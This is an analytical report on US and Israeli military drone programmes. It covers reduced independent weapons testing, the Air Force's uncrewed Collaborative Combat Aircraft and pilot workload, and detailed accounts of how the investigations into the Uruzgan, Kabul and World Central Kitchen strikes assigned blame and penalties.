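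### What has happened to testing since

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some left because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight. In *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight counted 99 removals, including operational testing of the Army's new rifle.

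A service can still test a weapon that has left the list, so these numbers measure lost oversight rather than cancelled tests. But the service that wants the weapon is then also the one judging it, which Congress was trying to prevent in 1983. The letter from Senator Warren's office also refers to the services reducing their own testing capabilities.

GAO found that the office was less able to oversee the programmes that remained. Its action officers, who each assess particular weapons, told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. The gaps in expertise included electronic warfare, such as jamming radars and radios. When Hegseth stopped the contractors' work, the office also lost access to test data for about two months, because a contractor managed the database. Overworked staff have a reason to stress their workload, but the loss of access to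 the database is easier to verify. GAO's interviewees warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults. It is too early to judge the cut by failures on the battlefield, because a weapon that testers neglected in 2025 may not be used in combat for years.

The office already oversaw few of the programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster purchasing route that skips some traditional steps. It received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026 its oversight list still included only 15 of about 110. Action officers feared the services could choose this pathway to avoid some tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

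The public also has less access to the office's findings. The office published its annual report in March 2026, but by July 31 it had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. In *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, Terrill (2026) reports that congressional leaders demanded an explanation. If one of these weapons later kills the wrong people, lawyers and journalists will find it harder to learn whether testers had warned about it.

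### Uncrewed jets under a fighter pilot's direction

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft are large uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside its crewed fighters. Their nickname is "loyal wingman", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). The Air Force has ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. It wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032, according to Trevithick's *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (2026).

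The pilot directs the uncrewed jet by giving commands on a tablet rather than steering it, according to officers in the Air & Space Forces Association's panel discussion *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). A data link carries each command to the jet, where software determines how to execute it. The jet then reports back so that the pilot can check that the software interpreted the command correctly. One set of software keeps the aircraft flying safely and another handles tactics, so engineers can replace the tactical software without changing the flight controls. In February 2026 they switched from one company's tactical software to another's mid-flight.

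F-22 pilots will be the first to direct the jets from the air. One of them controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit for the first time in October 2026 (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). The next month, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that several of the jets had flown together and practised attacking aircraft beyond visual range.

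### The experimental unit

The Air Force set up the Experimental Operations Unit in 2023 to work out how to use these jets before the first production aircraft arrived. The unit began with two officers, one of them Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, a drone pilot, and the other an F-35 pilot. Both had taught at the Air Force's elite weapons school and worked in operational testing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Kill More, Die Less’*, the unit became the equivalent of a squadron in June 2025, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, with Jensen in command.

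The unit tries out tactics in simulators and then in the air, and practises maintaining the jets and moving them between bases. In an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California, the unit's members ran every FQ-44 flight without engineers or test pilots at the controls. Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme* dates the exercise to early April 2026. A later exercise at Creech in Nevada tested whether people at several locations could direct the aircraft in turn. Anduril says this arrangement should reduce the number of people needed, according to Air Data News' *US Air Force tests how small teams will operate*.

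Jensen said his staff talk to the software companies almost daily and treat the tactical software much like a student pilot. They give it harder tasks only after it has shown it can stay in its assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft. The programme's contracts pay the companies to act on the staff's feedback. Jensen hopes operators will one day report a fault after a flight and get corrected software the next morning, but he said this "might be a little ways off".

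There is good evidence that the unit has influenced the software and the equipment around the aircraft. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* reports that the unit has also told researchers what it needs from a tool that lets pilots question the software about its decisions after a mission. But none of these accounts mentions a change to the airframe. Both companies had passed their critical design review, which largely settles a design, by October 2024, about 18 months before the unit's members first ran flights by themselves. The unit's influence therefore resembles that of the early Predator crews, who changed how people worked with the aircraft more than the aircraft itself.

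The unit can't replace an independent tester. Its members are exceptionally skilled, so a display they find manageable may still overwhelm an average pilot. They also help shape the product, which could make it harder for them to fail it. The Air Force's own operational test centre partly makes up for this by observing the exercises. Its commander said in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* that his teams could use the exercises to gather data well before the normal process would.

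### How many jets one pilot can direct

The Air Force has not announced how many uncrewed jets it expects one pilot to direct, and the number was still unclear in December 2026. In January 2025 it was classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. Air Force leaders had earlier suggested two to five, with two the most likely. Lockheed Martin's chief executive said that its F-35 fighter could already control eight.

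The main public argument for giving each pilot more uncrewed aircraft comes from Major General Joseph Kunkel, who led planning for the Air Force's future mix of aircraft. He said in 2025 that tests and simulations had supported bigger groups than expected because fairly simple software had reduced the pilot's workload. He did not give error rates or workload scores. The Navy has also had F-35 pilots direct several uncrewed jets by tablet in a simulator, according to NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics Joint Simulation Environment*. Lockheed's figure of eight may show only that an F-35 can send commands to that many aircraft, and the company benefits if customers believe the figure.

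Later statements are less optimistic. In February 2026 Jensen called the mental burden of managing the extra aircraft "quite high", though he expected better software to reduce it. On December 1 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's purchasing office, said that operators in general already faced a "massive cognitive load" and that connecting everything risked "drowning people in the data". Both men want the programme to succeed, so their warnings deserve more weight than a manufacturer's promise.

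Research on missile control doesn't settle the matter either, because the operators in the simulation that Cummings and colleagues described were not also flying a fighter and trying to survive. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* suggests dividing the work. Pilots would direct the uncrewed jets when a mission needs quick adjustments, and command centres would direct them when many aircraft must concentrate on one objective. That would reduce the pilot's workload, but the jets would depend more on long-distance communications, which an enemy could jam.

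### Human systems integration under the faster rules

Department of Defense Instruction 5000.95, issued in 2022, makes human systems integration part of every weapons programme manager's job. From early in a weapon's development, managers have to plan for the people who will use and maintain it. The instruction also covers safety, living conditions and the crew's protection.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, wants to measure how usable a system is and how much workload, fatigue and frustration it causes. It considers this work "more critical than ever" because of AI and complex software, but Hegseth's 2025 memorandum on the office does not mention it. DOT&E says surveys are often the only way to measure these things. Surveys of Patriot's users missed how automation had changed their job, which is a reason for caution about this method.

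The faster purchasing rules can weaken this planning even though they don't waive it. Programmes on the middle tier pathway are supposed to finish within five years, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). That leaves less time to study operators and redesign a display that confuses them. Hegseth's wider purchasing reform also calls for combined tests with less duplication. Combining tests could involve operators sooner, but it could also remove the only trial in which ordinary crews would have used the finished weapon.

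The Air Force presents its uncrewed fighters as a model for the reform. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, said in the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that an "85% solution" today was "infinitely better" than a perfect one that never arrives. Big Safari took a similar approach to the Predator and left out the study of how crews read their screens.

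## The 2010 Uruzgan strike and the blame placed on a Predator crew

Predator crews had flown armed missions over Afghanistan for more than eight years when one of them helped bring about an attack on a civilian convoy on February 21, 2010. The crew watched the convoy's three vehicles for more than three hours from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, but the Predator never fired. Two Army helicopters fired on the vehicles on a mountain road near the border between Uruzgan and Daikundi provinces, killing at least 15 people.

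Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from two records. The first, *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011), contains the crew's conversations and radio traffic, which the Los Angeles Times had obtained. The second is the file of the U.S. Army investigation under Major General Timothy McHale, whose team interviewed more than 50 witnesses. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, which is based on that file, argues that critics who relied on the transcript alone blamed the crew too much. Neither record includes the drone's video, so outsiders can't judge how visible the children in the convoy were.

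### The convoy and the people watching it

Before dawn, about a dozen American Special Forces soldiers and a group of Afghan troops landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan, to search for insurgents. An Army captain commanded the operation. At about 5 a.m. the crew of an AC-130, a heavily armed attack plane, spotted vehicles a few miles to the north that the captain could not see from the ground.

The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, condensed from a Los Angeles Times reconstruction, reports that two drivers flashed their headlights at 5:08. Six minutes later, the ground team radioed that its commander intended "to destroy the vehicles and the personnel". To do so, he had to identify weapons and establish that the group posed an imminent threat.

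The vehicles carried more than 30 people from villages in Daikundi, including shopkeepers, students, patients and families visiting relatives. Most were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety.

The AC-130 ran low on fuel and left at 5:34. From then on, the captain depended on the Predator crew for his view of the convoy. The Predator's pilot was an Air Force captain, and its sensor operator was a technical sergeant. Their mission intelligence coordinator exchanged typed messages with video analysts, known as screeners, watching the same video at Hurlburt Field in Florida.

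The screeners could also type to the Special Forces command post at Kandahar, but they could not contact the troops at Khod. Only the pilot spoke by radio to the ground team's air controller, who could not read the typed messages. Anything a screener noticed therefore had to pass through the coordinator, the pilot and the controller before it reached the captain.

### The reports of children

Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* follows these messages minute by minute. At 5:36 the screeners typed that at least one child was near an SUV, and two minutes later they reported two children. The sensor operator said, "I don't think they have kids out at this hour." The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles.

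The pilot then told the controller about a "possible rifle" and "two possible children". The screeners had also called the weapon "possible", but in the messages that a sergeant later read to McHale's team, they described the children without that word. The sergeant maintained that every such report had been tentative. The pilot said he added "possible" when the crew was unsure of a screener's judgment. The ground team therefore heard the rifle and the children described as equally uncertain, although the screeners had been firmer about the children.

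At 5:40 the screeners wrote that a man had helped a child into an SUV. The crew thought they saw a struggle in the back of the pickup. Without consulting the screeners, the pilot told the controller that he had seen the "potential use of human shields". It is unclear whether the crew was reinterpreting the screeners' message or describing something else. The squadron's commander later argued that mentioning human shields would make everyone more cautious about shooting. But the phrase also implied that the other passengers were Taliban.

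About two hours later, the pilot passed on the screeners' latest count of 21 "military-age males", no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed that they were about 12, and the pilot answered "early teens", again without asking the screeners. The screeners then accepted that description and changed their count from two possible children to one adolescent, so they shared responsibility with the crew for how the report changed. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. He later told McHale that he would count a boy as young as 13 as a military-age male.

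The instructions given to the helicopter crews no longer mentioned the children. Dead Wild Roses' *Murder, by the numbers* (2015) reproduces an account in which the crews heard only about 21 military-age males and at least three weapons.

The Predator crew also failed to pass on a warning about the convoy's direction. Shortly before 7 a.m., two F-15 jets flew over, infuriating the captain, who had asked for helicopters and wanted the aircraft kept out of earshot. The convoy then turned west. The controller wondered whether it was trying to flank his troops or avoid them, and the pilot said he couldn't tell. The main screener thought the vehicles were leaving the area and typed that they were "too far away from blue [friendly] forces to be flanking." The coordinator dismissed this, and the pilot never gave her assessment to the controller.

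The pilot told McHale's team that continuing to treat the convoy as a possible threat was "the most conservative call" because it kept American troops safe. One of the investigators, a former brigade commander, had understood "conservative" to mean not firing.

### The command posts

The command post at Kandahar was supposed to give the ground team's captain analysis and advice. The Army had moved the major who would normally have supervised the night shift to planning another operation, though the shift's last hours were the most dangerous part of the night. His replacement, also a captain, had been in the job for three weeks with little training, and his commander called him "barely adequate". Three officers senior to him were available but asleep. He acknowledged the ground team's reports without waking any of them or calling a lawyer, and the log has no entries for two hours after 5:36.

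A more experienced captain took over at 7:35 and sent for the military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. Cowan asked how far the vehicles were from the troops, and a sergeant measured almost 13 kilometres. Cowan saw no hostile act or intent and recommended a show of force instead of an attack.

At Bagram, the next headquarters up, Colonel Gus Benton had walked into the operations centre and asked, "Have we dropped?" At 8:20 he telephoned Kandahar's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit, who understood that Benton wanted a strike. Benton believed the vehicles were approaching Khod. Investigators later pointed out that a symbol on the video showed the vehicles heading southwest. "Well I missed that," Benton said. The investigators also pointed out that by the time of the attack the vehicles were much farther from the village than when the Americans first saw them.

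After hearing Cowan's advice, Petit chose to send Apache attack helicopters to stop the vehicles, if possible without firing, so that troops could search them. Geographical Imaginations' *Angry Eyes (2)* reports that the ground commander never learned of this plan. His satellite radio was probably switched off to save its batteries. To reach him, Kandahar would have had to type a message to the Predator crew, who would have radioed the controller. The controller would then have asked him to turn on a satellite phone.

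Meanwhile, the captain had become more worried. His team was intercepting Taliban radio calls for fighters to gather, and his men reported women and children leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an approaching attack. He said he told Kandahar between 8:20 and 8:30 that he was about to strike. Investigators could not verify this because the surviving records of his reports stopped before 7 a.m.

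### The attack and the number of dead

The helicopters received clearance to fire at 8:43. Their crews believed they were rescuing soldiers in immediate danger. The captain had requested aircraft as a precaution, but the officers who relayed his request described it as an emergency. Missiles hit the first and third vehicles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the helicopters stopped firing when a crew saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children. By 9:15 the Predator crew had noticed the women and children too. The command posts took 12 hours to report the likely civilian casualties.

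Counts of the dead still differ. The Americans counted 15 or 16 men killed and 12 people wounded, including a woman and three children. Village elders said that 23 people had died, including two boys aged three and four. Other published counts run from 27 to 33. The Army later paid families for 23 deaths, at about $5,000 each. The payments suggest that the Army did not consider its own lower count final, though they don't prove that the elders were right.

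### Findings and penalties

U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) summarises McHale's criticism of three groups:

- **The Predator crew** reported inaccurately and "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force.
- **The ground force commander** had been patient, but he did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or where they were going.
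- **The command posts** functioned poorly and failed to give him evidence and analysis showing that the convoy was not hostile.

McHale used his harshest language for the crew. He called their reporting "unprofessional" and attributed it to a "Top Gun" mentality at Creech. He took the phrase from a senior pilot there, who told him that everyone wanted to use weapons against the enemy. McHale also found that the ground commander had too much to do because the command posts gave him so little help.

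The penalties went to officers outside the Predator crew, and nobody faced a court-martial. McHale recommended reprimands or admonishments for three Army commanders and three staff officers. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, then reprimanded four officers, including leaders at battalion and brigade level, and gave two junior officers letters of admonishment, a milder penalty that stayed in their local files. The Los Angeles Times noted that a reprimand usually ends an officer's career. The published announcement did not name the six or specify whether the captain who ordered the attack was among them.

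McHale could not recommend discipline for the Predator crew because they belonged to the Air Force and his investigation was for the Army. McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate them. In a US Air Force (2010) statement, General Schwartz, the service's chief of staff, acknowledged that "mistakes were made". The statement also stressed that the service's drones had fired no weapons.

Brigadier General Robert Otto completed the Air Force's review in July 2010. He conceded that the crew's "faulty communications clouded the picture", but found no "Top Gun" mentality and no improper eagerness to attack. The Air Force released only five of the review's 38 pages. No published account reports any punishment of the crew.

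Otto's independence is questionable because the commander of the crew's wing had ordered the review. His defence of the pilot is also unconvincing. He argued that the pilot was right to report only the convoy's position and direction, and to leave the captain to decide whether it was flanking or leaving. But the captain never received a screener's opinion, so he could not weigh it. The pilot had also interpreted what he saw when he reported human shields.

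McHale's investigators apparently never interviewed the coordinator or the two sensor operators who worked that shift. One of the sensor operators had disputed the reports of children, and the coordinator had dismissed the screener's warning about the convoy's direction.

### How much the crew could have prevented

The pilot weakened the first report of children, announced human shields on thin evidence and left out the screener's view that the convoy was leaving. This record contradicts the squadron commander's argument that the crew had expressed their frustration only among themselves and that it never affected what the pilot said over the radio. The pilot could have avoided these mistakes without better equipment or more staff by reading the screeners' messages aloud. One of the investigators counted 13 passages in which the crew had altered the screeners' assessments. These changes are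 the best case for holding the crew personally responsible, and that case does not depend on their crude jokes, which did no harm by themselves.

The report of children might have changed someone's mind if it had been passed on unaltered. Cowan reasoned that because the video was so poor, anyone a screener could recognise as a child must be fairly young. But the ground captain heard about early teens, and he had worked with Afghan forces whose fighters were as young as 12.

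However, the captain's belief that he faced an attack did not start with the Predator crew. His team had announced his intention to destroy the vehicles before the Predator pilot first thought he saw a rifle. The Afghan soldiers with him said that nobody drove down that road at night with lights on except to reinforce the Taliban. The squadron's commander had better grounds for complaining that the controller had been "leaning extremely far forward" from the start. The controller had also considered that the convoy might be avoiding his troops, so the screener's opinion might not have persuaded him. He answered "Travelled north" when McHale's team asked what the travellers could have done to prevent the attack.

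The crew also did not decide who would staff Kandahar or whether to fire. The clearest opportunity to prevent the attack came after 8:20, when the officers at Kandahar had an accurate distance, a lawyer's objection and eventually a safer plan. They thought they had plenty of time, and might have tried harder to reach the ground commander if they had known how close he was to attacking. The day-shift captain told McHale that if the commander had announced that he was about to attack, "we would have stopped that".

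The system also depended on one crew to relay what the screeners saw, and gave the screeners no way to check what the ground team had heard. The screeners were astonished when the first vehicle exploded. A more careful pilot would have made the system work better that morning, but another careless pilot could have caused the same problem later. Some blame also fell on the main screener, a contractor. Major Keric Clanahan, an Air Force lawyer, wrote in 2013 that the decision to strike rested largely on a civilian contractor's analysis. Geographical Imaginations rejects this claim because the screener had doubted that the convoy was a threat.

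McHale judged that the attack complied with the rules of engagement but went against the intent of McChrystal's 2009 directive on limiting air strikes that might kill civilians. His finding also suggests that the organisation bears some responsibility, because punishing people who break the rules will not prevent deaths that the rules allow. Holder (2021) uses the attack in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* to challenge the claim that following the laws of war is enough to protect civilians.

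The crew therefore deserved part of the blame, but the organisational failures mattered more, because competent command posts could have corrected the crew's reports. McHale faulted both. News coverage was less balanced, with headlines from Stars and Stripes and CTV News blaming the drone crew, although the CTV article also mentioned commanders' flawed analysis. In public, the crew became something like a moral crumple zone, but unlike the people Elish had in mind, they had real control over part of what went wrong, and the known penalties fell on others.

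### Changes to training and communication

McChrystal ordered changes to units' training before they went to Afghanistan. Trainers were to use harder practice scenarios, case studies and a standard vocabulary for stressful operations. A mobile team would assess and train command posts in the field, including on how to identify combatants. The units McHale had criticised had to retrain in reporting civilian casualties. McChrystal also asked the Air Force for guidance on using remotely piloted aircraft.

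Some of the changes concerned wording. McHale wanted to ban "military-age male" because troops had come to assume it meant an enemy. Special Forces officers objected, but McChrystal agreed with McHale. The journalist Nick Turse found the term still in use in 2013. An Army handbook of 2012 warned that "flanking" could lead people to assume hostile intent without evidence. In November 2011 General John Allen, then commander of the NATO force, went further and told troops to presume that every Afghan was a civilian unless it was apparent that they were not. The Predator crew had instead treated the absence of visible weapons as a sign that the men were hiding them.

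Better vocabulary alone could not fix the way people shared information. In April 2011 a drone strike killed American troops in Helmand province, after a mission that again connected people at distant sites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, the Marines were in Afghanistan, the drone crew in Nevada, an analyst in Indiana and the intelligence coordinator in California. More than a decade after Uruzgan, Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the Air Force's inspector general had identified confirmation bias and limited communication among the causes of a strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

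## Kabul 2021 and the Gaza aid convoy 2024: two inquiries, two outcomes

An American drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021, killed an aid worker, two other men and seven children. The Pentagon defended the strike for 19 days, then admitted the mistake and punished nobody. On April 1, 2024, Israeli drones killed seven people working for World Central Kitchen, an American charity bringing food into Gaza. Israel accepted responsibility the next day, and by April 5 its military had removed two officers from their posts and reprimanded three more. In both cases, investigators concluded that the people directing the drones sincerely believed they were attacking militants.

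### Eight hours over Kabul

Three days before the Kabul strike, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the city's airport, where the United States was evacuating people before its final withdrawal. The bomber belonged to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command, gave a timeline of what followed in a press briefing (CENTCOM, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command*, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, American leaders at the airport and the team directing the drones received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of which conflicted. The intelligence repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six Reaper drones watched a compound that analysts had linked to ISIS-K planners.

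At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped there. Two men got out, took a bag from a third and drove away. The drones followed them. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for the aid group Nutrition and Education International. The bag seemed important because the airport bomber had used a computer bag, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*.

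Ahmadi drove to a compound that housed the aid group's office. Around the time his passengers were unloading bags and jugs there, the Americans received intelligence that an ISIS-K leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. That afternoon, men at the compound loaded the car with items that the Americans took for explosives. Reporters from The New York Times and The Washington Post later concluded that he had been carrying water, according to Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021).

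At 4:51 p.m., after dropping off his passengers, Ahmadi backed into his family's courtyard, about three kilometres from the airport. The strike cell, the team in Qatar directing the operation, thought a man who walked up to the car was an accomplice. They attacked then because the car had stopped, which they believed would reduce the risk to civilians. A Hellfire missile hit the car at 4:53. Five of the seven children who died were seven or younger, according to a list published by CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war.

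McKenzie stressed that this was "not a rushed strike", but he also told reporters that the team had no time to study a "pattern of life", meaning how the people they were watching normally behaved. These statements can both be true, because the team had eight hours of video showing where the car went but could not have known that this was an ordinary working day without knowing Ahmadi's routine. They interpreted each stop in light of the first, so the later stops made them more confident without adding much evidence.

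The teams operating the drones could give the strike cell context only through a secure chat system, as the video analysts at Uruzgan had done eleven years earlier. A child was visible in the courtyard two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed in time. The CIA warned that civilians, possibly including children, were probably in the area. *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, by Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand, reports that the warning came just after the launch.

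### From a "righteous" strike to an "honest mistake"

On the day of the strike, a Central Command spokesman said "significant secondary explosions" showed the car had held a large amount of explosives. McKenzie later said a propane tank behind the car had most likely caused the fireball.

People inside the command knew about the civilians much sooner than the public did. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* describes witness statements that The New York Times obtained. One witness learned of possible civilian deaths about 20 minutes after the strike, and within three hours analysts believed that three children had died. Central Command publicly acknowledged the possibility of civilian casualties that day. But on September 1 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". McKenzie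 withdrew that defence on September 17, a week after the Times had identified Ahmadi. He apologised and said he was "fully responsible".

The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, then ordered a new investigation by the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said. Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. His full report is classified, but the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises it on one page. He blamed "execution errors" combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of law, but recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission, and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike.

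Said told reporters that nobody's conduct amounted to criminal negligence and described an "aggregate process breakdown", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). CBS News reported that he called the strike "an honest mistake". He warned against drawing wider conclusions from it because the team had been under unusual time pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that this view is too narrow and that his own account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole drone programme.

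Said left discipline to the chain of command, which could have fired people, retrained them or withdrawn their qualifications. McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, the head of Special Operations Command, reviewed the report and recommended no punishment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*. Austin accepted their advice. His spokesman, John Kirby, said the failure "was not the result of negligence, misconduct, or poor leadership", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *No military personnel to be punished for botched Afghan strike*.

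McKenzie was a poor choice for this review. He had accepted full responsibility for the strike, so he was advising partly on his own conduct. A general from outside his command might have reached the same conclusion, but the public would have had more reason to trust it.

### The strikes on the aid convoy

The fullest public account of the Gaza strikes comes from Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin. The Australian government appointed him to review Israel's response because one of the dead, Zomi Frankcom, was Australian. He had no power to compel evidence, but he visited Israel and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video, which let him judge what the operators saw. The video had no sound, so he could not hear what they said.

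DFAT's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024) says that World Central Kitchen had agreed its vehicles, staff and route with the Israeli military's aid liaison office. Southern Command, which ran the war in Gaza, sent out the movement plan in an annex hours after the main order. Israeli investigators found that the details never reached the brigade in the area or its drone operators.

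That evening, a locally hired guard on one of the aid trucks fired into the air. The drone operator saw this, and the brigade's fire support commander, the major who guided the strikes, thought Hamas was hijacking the convoy. The brigade asked the liaison office to check with the charity. The office eventually reached the charity's American headquarters, which contacted an employee in Gaza by WhatsApp. The employee replied that the guards had "fake guns". This exchange apparently continued after the strikes began.

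When the convoy reached a warehouse, the operators saw 15 to 20 people around the charity's escort cars, including two to four gunmen. The major and the brigade's chief of staff classified the gunmen as Hamas and asked permission to attack the cars. Their superiors refused because the aid trucks were too close. The division commander then directed that no more strikes take place around humanitarian convoys that night, and the brigade commander passed this on to the chief of staff.

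The gunmen drove north in a separate car. A drone followed them for about three minutes, but they reached another warehouse before the brigade could attack. The charity's three cars drove west towards the coast. A driver had put an object into one of them, and an operator had mistaken it for a gun. The charity's roof markings were invisible to the drones at night. According to The Jerusalem Post, the drone unit thought these were different vehicles from the ones it had orders not to attack. The brigade staff decided that the situation had changed and that they could now strike.

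The drones hit the three cars between 11:09 and 11:13 p.m., about two minutes apart. Two people survived the first strike and ran to the second car. After the second strike, two survivors reached the third car, and the third strike killed everyone in it. Binskin estimated that the first strike killed one person, the second two and the third four.

The brigade broke the military's procedures and rules of engagement by attacking the second and third cars without again identifying who was inside. Six of the seven victims probably died in those two strikes. Binskin attributed the first strike to misidentification and to an apparent failure to follow the intent of the division commander's direction. The Israel Defense Forces' *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024) went further, describing all three strikes as serious violations of commands and procedures. That description seems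 right, because any strike in that area needed the division commander's approval and Binskin records none.

### Penalties without a prosecution

A retired general completed the Israeli fact-finding inquiry in less than 72 hours. The chief of the general staff then penalised five officers.

| Officer | Part in the events | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fire support commander, a major | Classified the gunmen as Hamas and guided the strikes | Removed from post |
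| Brigade chief of staff, a reserve colonel | Classified the gunmen as Hamas; received the direction against more strikes near aid convoys | Removed from post |
| Brigade commander, a colonel | Passed on the direction | Formal reprimand |
| Division commander, a brigadier general | Issued the direction | Formal reprimand |
| Head of Southern Command, a major general | Led the headquarters that failed to pass on the convoy's plan | Formal reprimand |

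The Israeli military announced no penalty for the drone operators, although one of them had mistaken an object for a gun. It reprimanded the division commander even though he had tried to prevent further strikes. The Jerusalem Post explains that the military faulted senior officers for lacking standing orders that would have made their troops more cautious.

Binskin judged Israel's response timely, appropriate and, with some exceptions, sufficient. He recommended an official apology and suggested compensation for the families. He noted that a senior officer in the brigade had signed a letter in January 2024 calling for limits on aid to Gaza. He concluded that nobody had knowingly attacked the charity, but left Israel's military lawyers to consider the letter. World Central Kitchen wanted an independent commission and said the Israeli military could not credibly investigate itself.

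The military's lawyers did not decide whether to open a criminal investigation until August 19, 2026. The Chief Military Prosecutor made the decision because the Military Advocate General, who heads the military's legal branch, had stood aside over a professional acquaintance with someone involved. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) announced that, despite "serious failures", there was no reasonable suspicion of a crime. The prosecutor therefore closed the case without a criminal investigation or further penalties.

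The published reasons have two weaknesses. They mention that the cars had left their agreed route, but Binskin found that the brigade had decided to attack before the cars turned south towards Rafah. They also leave out the refused request and the failure to identify the second and third cars. Binskin pointed out in 2024 that Israeli prosecutors could charge soldiers with disobeying orders, including rules of engagement, even without enough evidence to charge them with unlawful killing. The 2026 announcement does not explain why the prosecutor ruled out this lesser charge.

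The victims' families called the decision an "insult", according to Legal Action Worldwide (2026), a legal aid group. Rosa DeLauro, a senior Democrat in the U.S. House of Representatives, called it "a miscarriage of justice", JNS's *Senior House Democrat* reported. Israel's foreign ministry replied that the military had identified the failures and taken significant disciplinary measures. *Israeli Commander Says He’s “Not Sorry” For Ordering WCK Strike* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the officer who ordered the attack did not regret it.

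### Why the outcomes differed

The simplest explanation is that the Israeli officers broke rules and the Americans didn't, and it explains the two removals well. The major and the chief of staff followed neither the specific direction nor the specific procedure they had. Said found no comparable breach in Kabul, at least in the part of his findings the Pentagon published.

Whether anyone breaks a rule depends partly on how strict the rules are, so a team working under looser rules can make an equally deadly mistake without breaking them. In Gaza, a general had to approve any strike in the area, and the brigade had to identify each car separately. In Kabul, the strike cell acted under self-defence rules that required only "reasonable certainty" of an imminent threat.

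Armed forces sometimes punish officers even when no rule was broken. Israel reprimanded the head of Southern Command for his overall responsibility for the convoy strike. McKenzie claimed the same responsibility for the Kabul strike but received no penalty. American commanders had also reprimanded officers over Uruzgan, although the investigation found that the attack complied with the rules of engagement. The Pentagon could therefore have reprimanded someone over Kabul, but chose not to.

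The victims' nationality may also have mattered. Everyone killed in the Kabul strike was Afghan. In Gaza, the dead were three Britons, an Australian, a Pole, an American-Canadian and a Palestinian. The Gaza victims' charity work does not fully explain the difference in punishment, since Ahmadi also worked for a charity. Another Israeli case supports the nationality explanation. On February 20, 2024, six weeks before the convoy strikes, an Israeli shell killed two Palestinian women in a building that belonged to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. Prosecutors did not announce until August 2026 that they had told commanders to consider disciplinary measures. However, the troops had fired a single shell at a building they believed was a threat, and the military did not report that they had ignored an order, so the cases differ in more than the victims' nationality.

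On the day it closed the World Central Kitchen case, the Israeli military opened criminal investigations into two incidents with Palestinian victims, so the victims' nationality does not explain its decisions about prosecution. In one incident, Israeli fire killed five-year-old Hind Rajab, six of her relatives and two paramedics. In the other, troops killed 15 people, including medical workers, at Tel al-Sultan. Both cases had attracted wide attention. The military had withdrawn its first account of Tel al-Sultan after footage showed clearly marked emergency vehicles with flashing lights, according to PBS.

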